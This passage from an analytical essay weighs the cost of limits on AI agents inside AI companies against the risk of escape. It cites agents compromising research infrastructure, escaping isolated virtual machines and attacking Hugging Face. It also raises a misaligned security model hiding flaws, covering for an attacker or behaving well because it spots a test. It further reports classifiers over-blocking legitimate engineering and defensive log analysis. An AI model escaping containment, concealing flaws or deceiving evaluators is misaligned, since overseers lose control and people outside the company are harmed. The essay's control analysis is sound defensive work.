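In the example of the crashing training jobs, Claude could test settings on live jobs without a long approval process. If it had instead needed permission for ten tests and waited 15 minutes each time, the repair would have taken four and a half hours, more than twice as long but still far less than two days. If each request had also taken three minutes of an engineer's time, the approvals would have taken half an hour in total.

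The engineer's time may matter more than the agent's. Some researchers at OpenAI run four or more agents at once, so they can turn to another task while one agent waits. They can't do that if all the agents are asking them for permission. An automatic check that takes seconds would remove most of the delay, though it could make mistakes.

OpenAI has published some figures on how security restrictions affected its research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, although this period also included a two-week pause in training the latest models.

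A second restriction, on 7 August, applied only to Astra and required it to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If the two groups cover all the work OpenAI analysed, these percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%.

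The restriction therefore changed what researchers worked on much more than how much computing power they used. They may still have lost more than 2% of their progress, because a company may learn less about its next model from experiments on an older one. The figures also cover research on Astra rather than research by agents, so how much progress is lost by making agents wait for permission is still a guess.

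### Interruptions from imprecise limits

A limit aimed at hacking may also block ordinary engineering. Anthropic measured this with FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks that include physics simulation, computational biology and making code run faster on AI chips. Safety classifiers monitored the models as they worked, and when a classifier blocked a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 took over.

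The classifiers blocked 42% of Fable 5's requests, affecting 26% of its attempts at the tasks. For Opus 5, they blocked 5% of requests and affected 4% of attempts. These classifiers cover biology as well as hacking, so some blocks may have been unrelated to cybersecurity.

Fable 5 scored 33.7% on the benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% when it did all the tasks itself. If Fable 5's interrupted attempts did only as well as Opus 4.8's average, its uninterrupted attempts must have averaged

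(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) / 0.74 = 39.0%.

On that assumption, the interruptions lowered Fable 5's score by about five points, or roughly an eighth. The estimate would change if the blocked tasks were unusually hard or easy, or if Fable 5 had nearly finished them before Opus 4.8 took over.

Opus 5 had almost the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it was allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. This may explain part of the difference in interruptions, which suggests that drawing the boundary more carefully can avoid interrupting a lot of work. Other differences between the models may also have contributed.

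These classifiers protect against misuse by customers, and a developer could set different rules for its own staff. A blocked task can also go to another model. A training filter that made the same mistakes would be harder to correct, because the model would lack useful knowledge in every task, and researchers would notice worse work but no interruptions.

### Moved staff, freezes and delays

Developers already give up time and money for safety in other ways. In the security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If the 150 engineers were away for two to three months, the move used about 25 to 38 engineer-years.

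The same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. The freeze delayed new tasks but also improved the existing ones.

Incidents led to further stops. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after that summer's incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an internal model after the model evaded restrictions and published its test results online. An employee quoted by Transformer said the company took down this "well loved system" even though doing so meant less "internal acceleration".

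On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had forced the delay. Amodei called it substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

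Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, because no outsider saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The article accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If the rule had applied to all three, capabilities researchers would have spent six weeks in total using an older model. They could have continued their research during that time, but without the new models' improvements.

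Stopping all work for six weeks would reduce a year's progress by about 11.5%. The training delay reduces it less because it holds up only one stage of one model. In the earlier example, blocking another 5% of the work reduced overall speed by 8%, or about four weeks a year. If 5% is realistic, limiting agents would slow progress no more than stopping all work for as long as Anthropic has accepted for pretraining. But the true share of work blocked could be much larger, especially for teams that work directly on weights and training systems.

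### Competition and the cost of an escape

Even a loss of four weeks a year is hard to accept if rivals don't share it. Other things being equal, a company with a three-month lead would lose it in about three years. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has also said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

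In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 staff of leading AI companies described the same intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development everywhere. Anthropic had similarly argued in June that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead.

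Investors didn't visibly punish the six-week delay, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. That is weak evidence about the delay's cost because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

The delay from a limit has to be weighed against the harm from an escape or a forced stop. Suppose a limit delays progress by c weeks a year, and a forced stop lasts H weeks. Counting only lost time, the limit is worthwhile if it prevents more than c / H stops a year. If the limit causes a delay of four weeks a year and a stop lasts two weeks, as OpenAI's pause did, the limit would have to prevent more than two stops a year. If a serious escape led to a 26-week stop, preventing one every six years would be enough.

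Short pauses alone therefore don't justify a limit that greatly slows research and engineering. The case for such a limit depends on rarer, more serious events and on harm other than lost weeks of work. An escaped model might be impossible to recover, and much of the damage could fall on people outside the company. A developer that considers only its own schedule will accept fewer limits than the public would want.

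Some people don't regard slower research as a loss. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. On either view, a limit that slows capabilities research could be useful even if it never prevents an escape.

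Limits on agents can also slow safety research by reducing how much agents can help with it. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

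A developer could exempt safety research from its limits, as Anthropic does with the 14-day wait. An exemption may be fairly safe for work done through an ordinary model server. Interpretability research is harder to exempt because it can require direct access to the weights that the limits are meant to protect.

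## Reserving hacking skill for a separate security model

A developer that removed hacking skill from all its agents would lose a very good tool for finding the flaws an agent would use to escape. It could instead keep the skill in one security model, reserve that model for approved work, and use agents that hack badly for everything else. AI companies already sell models roughly this way, but they designed the separation to restrict customers, not their own agents.

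### What a hacking model does for its developer

A sandbox may have flaws its builders don't know about, and a developer would rather have its own tester find them first. Anthropic already uses unreleased models to look for ways out of its sandboxes. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, its specialist model for such work, on the infrastructure that trains its models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), agents running this and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions.

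Flaws in widely used software matter too, because AI developers depend on it. GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI write working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Some kernel flaws let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine, so fixing them makes it harder for an agent with a limited account to do the same.

Finding a flaw doesn't help until somebody fixes it. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. But a serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, The Hacker News reported, and some maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down. If a specialist model found ten serious flaws a week in its developer's systems and each took two weeks to fix, about 20 would be unfixed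 at any time. An agent with little hacking skill could use the specialist's reports to escape, so the developer has to keep those reports from its other agents.

Everyday agents without hacking skill can still help repair flaws. For example, the public version of OpenAI's general model Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Inside a company, the security model could confirm that a flaw is exploitable and give an everyday agent only a description of the faulty code.

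### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | What everyday agents lack | How it can fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled model behind filters | Permission to use the skill | Someone evades the filters, or a copy runs without them | On sale |
| A general model beside a specialist | Some of the skill | The general model becomes a good hacker anyway | On sale, though the general models hack well |
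| A removable module | The skill, unless the module is loaded | Some skill remains, or an agent obtains the module | Experiments only |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and are the clearest example of one model behind filters. Fable's classifiers check for signs of an attack, including scouting a network and moving through it. Together with the filters for other subjects, such as biology, these classifiers sent requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

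The filters held up well against customers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the filters on any request, and found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable from making any progress on attack tasks, but Fable wasn't trying to evade them, and an escaping agent might.

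Similar filters could hinder an agent that attacked its sandbox while running on the company's normal model server, but not a rogue copy, which would run without them. A developer also couldn't use Fable's filters unchanged on its research agents, because Anthropic built some of those filters to block work that is part of the agents' job, such as writing the software for large training runs of leading language models.

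OpenAI sells specialist cybersecurity models alongside its general ones. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with further training. That training seems to have changed the model's willingness to hack more than its skill. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0% of a set of sensitive hacking requests. Sol completes 1.5%, or 2.0% with its outer filters removed, because it still refuses the rest. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at building exploits under ExploitBench's standard limit of 300 turns, though GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on some other tests, including ExploitGym.

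The later pair, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, are also close in hacking skill. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Reserving GPT-6 Cyber for a security team would therefore do little to stop a misaligned Astra agent, which has most of the same skill and wouldn't be bound by its training to refuse.

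Anthropic briefly had two models better suited to reserving hacking skill for security work. A company could have used Opus 5 for everyday work and kept Mythos 5.1, which was much better at hacking, for its security team. But Anthropic used both for its own research, and Opus 5.5 soon matched Mythos 5.1 at hacking.

Anthropic has since held back different skills in a leading model. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited gains in some abilities that could speed up AI development, such as optimising low-level code for AI chips. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, these abilities stayed roughly at the level of Opus 5.5 and agentic coding was unaffected. This suggests that developers might be able to hold back hacking in the same way, though hacking may be harder to separate from coding.

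The company could keep hacking skill in a removable module, like those Roland, Jin and their colleagues tested, that the model server adds to the network only for approved work. A copy that escaped without the module would lack most of the skill, and the company would need only one model.

The module would be easier to steal than the whole model. If it made up 5% of a 1-terabyte model, sending it out under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day would take half a day, compared with ten days for the whole model. An agent planning a rogue internal deployment would only need to load the module, not send it anywhere. The company should therefore store it outside the research cluster. The module also adds hacking skill to the same core model that does the everyday work, so if that model is misaligned, the security agent will be too.

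The controls around the existing products mostly check who the customer is. OpenAI verifies identities, requires legal statements about how customers will use its specialist models, and by default accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. The network rule wouldn't stop an internal agent that already works on an approved network. Since September, OpenAI has also required individuals in the programme to use hardware security keys, which might work better against agents. If an employee had to touch such a key to start the specialist model, an agent would have to persuade someone to do it.

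### An exposure example

Suppose a company's AI agents work a million hours a month and spend 2% of that time on security. If all the agents run on a model skilled at hacking, the company is exposed to that skill for a million hours a month. If only the security agents do, the exposure falls to 20,000 hours.

The risk falls by less, because security hours are more dangerous than most. The agent works close to the sandboxes and monitors that contain other agents, may know of flaws nobody has fixed, and often runs without its usual filters. Let an ordinary hour carry one unit of risk with a skilled agent and r units with a less skilled one, and let a security hour carry k units. For every 100 hours, the risk is

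98 + 2k with one skilled model for everything, and
98r + 2k with a separate specialist.

The table shows how much the specialist arrangement reduces the total.

| Risk of a security hour (k) | Everyday agents can't hack (r = 0) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 69% | 25% |
| 10 | 83% | 58% | 21% |
| 50 | 49% | 35% | 12% |

The values of r and k are illustrative, but 0.3 and 0.75 are close to the ratios of full exploits by Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz and ExploitBench. The everyday agents' remaining skill matters a great deal because they work 98% of the hours.

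Some evidence suggests that k is well above 1. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. All four occurred in hacking tests, but those tests were misconfigured, so they don't show how dangerous an hour of well-contained security work would be.

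Concentrating hacking skill in fewer agent hours makes close supervision practical. If a reviewer can check 20 agent hours in an hour and works 150 hours a month, seven people could review all the security work. Reviewing all one million agent hours would take more than 300 people. The company can also lower k by having the specialist work mainly on a replica of its network, so the specialist rarely needs an account on the real one.

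### When the specialist is misaligned

A specialist security model that wanted to escape would have the skill to try, and its work would give it a reason to be near the company's defences. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. It tested this restriction with ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult task surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking one of those services counts as a violation.

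GPT-6 Cyber did this in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. This is a large improvement, but the model may have practised on something similar. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that the model's training included a simulation of the July incident. A model with hidden aims might also behave well because it recognised the test. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-6 Cyber is less reckless more strongly than the claim that it has no hidden aims.

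A misaligned specialist might also leave a flaw unreported so that it or another agent could use it later. The developer could have a different model search the same code, but that wouldn't catch everything. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs found by Mythos. The specialist could hide such a bug with little risk of being caught. The developer could also plant flaws and see whether the specialist reports them, although it might recognise them as planted.

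### How the separation wears away

A security model's outputs can teach other models to hack. Companies train models partly on text that other models wrote, and records of successful attacks would be useful for training a coding model. Anthropic says outsiders already train models on Claude's outputs at industrial scale, and that this can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. A company could accidentally pass hacking skill from its security model to its other models in the same way.

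A developer therefore has to keep the specialist's transcripts, exploits and notes out of the training data for everyday agents, and out of the files those agents read. Customers' transcripts matter too. According to the CyberScoop report, OpenAI told users of its security programme that they can still opt out of having their usage included in training. Those who don't opt out may be supplying examples of expert hacking. OpenAI would have to keep these away from a general model if it wanted that model to stay bad at hacking.

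General models can also catch up without seeing any of this material. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on 10 August 2026, as "High" in hacking ability but below "Critical". Less than a month later it released Astra, a general model that reached Critical. If a company reserved its hacking work for GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, the model it used for everyday work would have been better at hacking by September. In the exposure example, r would then be at least 1, so the separation would no longer reduce the risk.

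### The refusals at Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face showed what can happen when defenders depend on models that won't help with hacking. The company's monitoring used a language model to sort through security alerts, which helped it discover the intrusion. Its staff then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, which would take one person about 140 hours at 30 seconds per event.

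According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The affected models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

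The responders switched to Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Cisco Talos, a security research group, says the switch delayed the response, and that most organisations don't have the expertise to change models so quickly.

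People drew different lessons from this. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called for giving all defenders powerful models without restrictions. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, argued in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* for "controlled capability allocation" instead of removing the safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

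OpenAI has moved towards Kothari's position. It gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. In August it also introduced a tier called Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters from general models for approved defensive work, including responding to attacks. The tier would probably have helped Hugging Face, but only if Hugging Face had been approved beforehand. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly concludes that a process for granting exceptions cannot replace a tested model.

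### Preparing for an attack by an internal agent

An AI developer could face the same problem if one of its own agents attacked it and its everyday agents couldn't analyse the attack. At Hugging Face, the problem was obvious because the filters blocked the requests. A model that lacked the necessary knowledge might instead give a confident but wrong account of the attack, and the staff might not notice the error while the attack continued.

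Analysing an attack doesn't require all the skills needed to carry one out. The responders needed a model that could read commands, trace stolen credentials and recognise an exploit, but it didn't have to write new exploits. A developer might therefore remove advanced exploit-writing from its everyday agents but leave them able to recognise attacks. This is another reason not to filter all security material out of the training data. The models that monitor other agents need this knowledge most, and they can do their job without a command line or access to the weights.

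For harder analysis, staff need a specialist security model that they can start within minutes. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, staff who needed a day to get approval to use the model would have to decide without it. The developer can approve a small group of responders in advance and have them practise on logs from simulated attacks.

The specialist should also be as independent as possible from the agent it investigates. If both came from the same base model, they might share hidden aims, and the specialist might cover for the attacker. An attacker who controlled the company's model server could also tamper with the specialist's answers. Using another developer's model on separate machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, reduces both dangers. But an internal agent could ask this model for hacking help if it could reach it, so the responders' machines should accept copies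 of logs from the research network and no requests from agents there.
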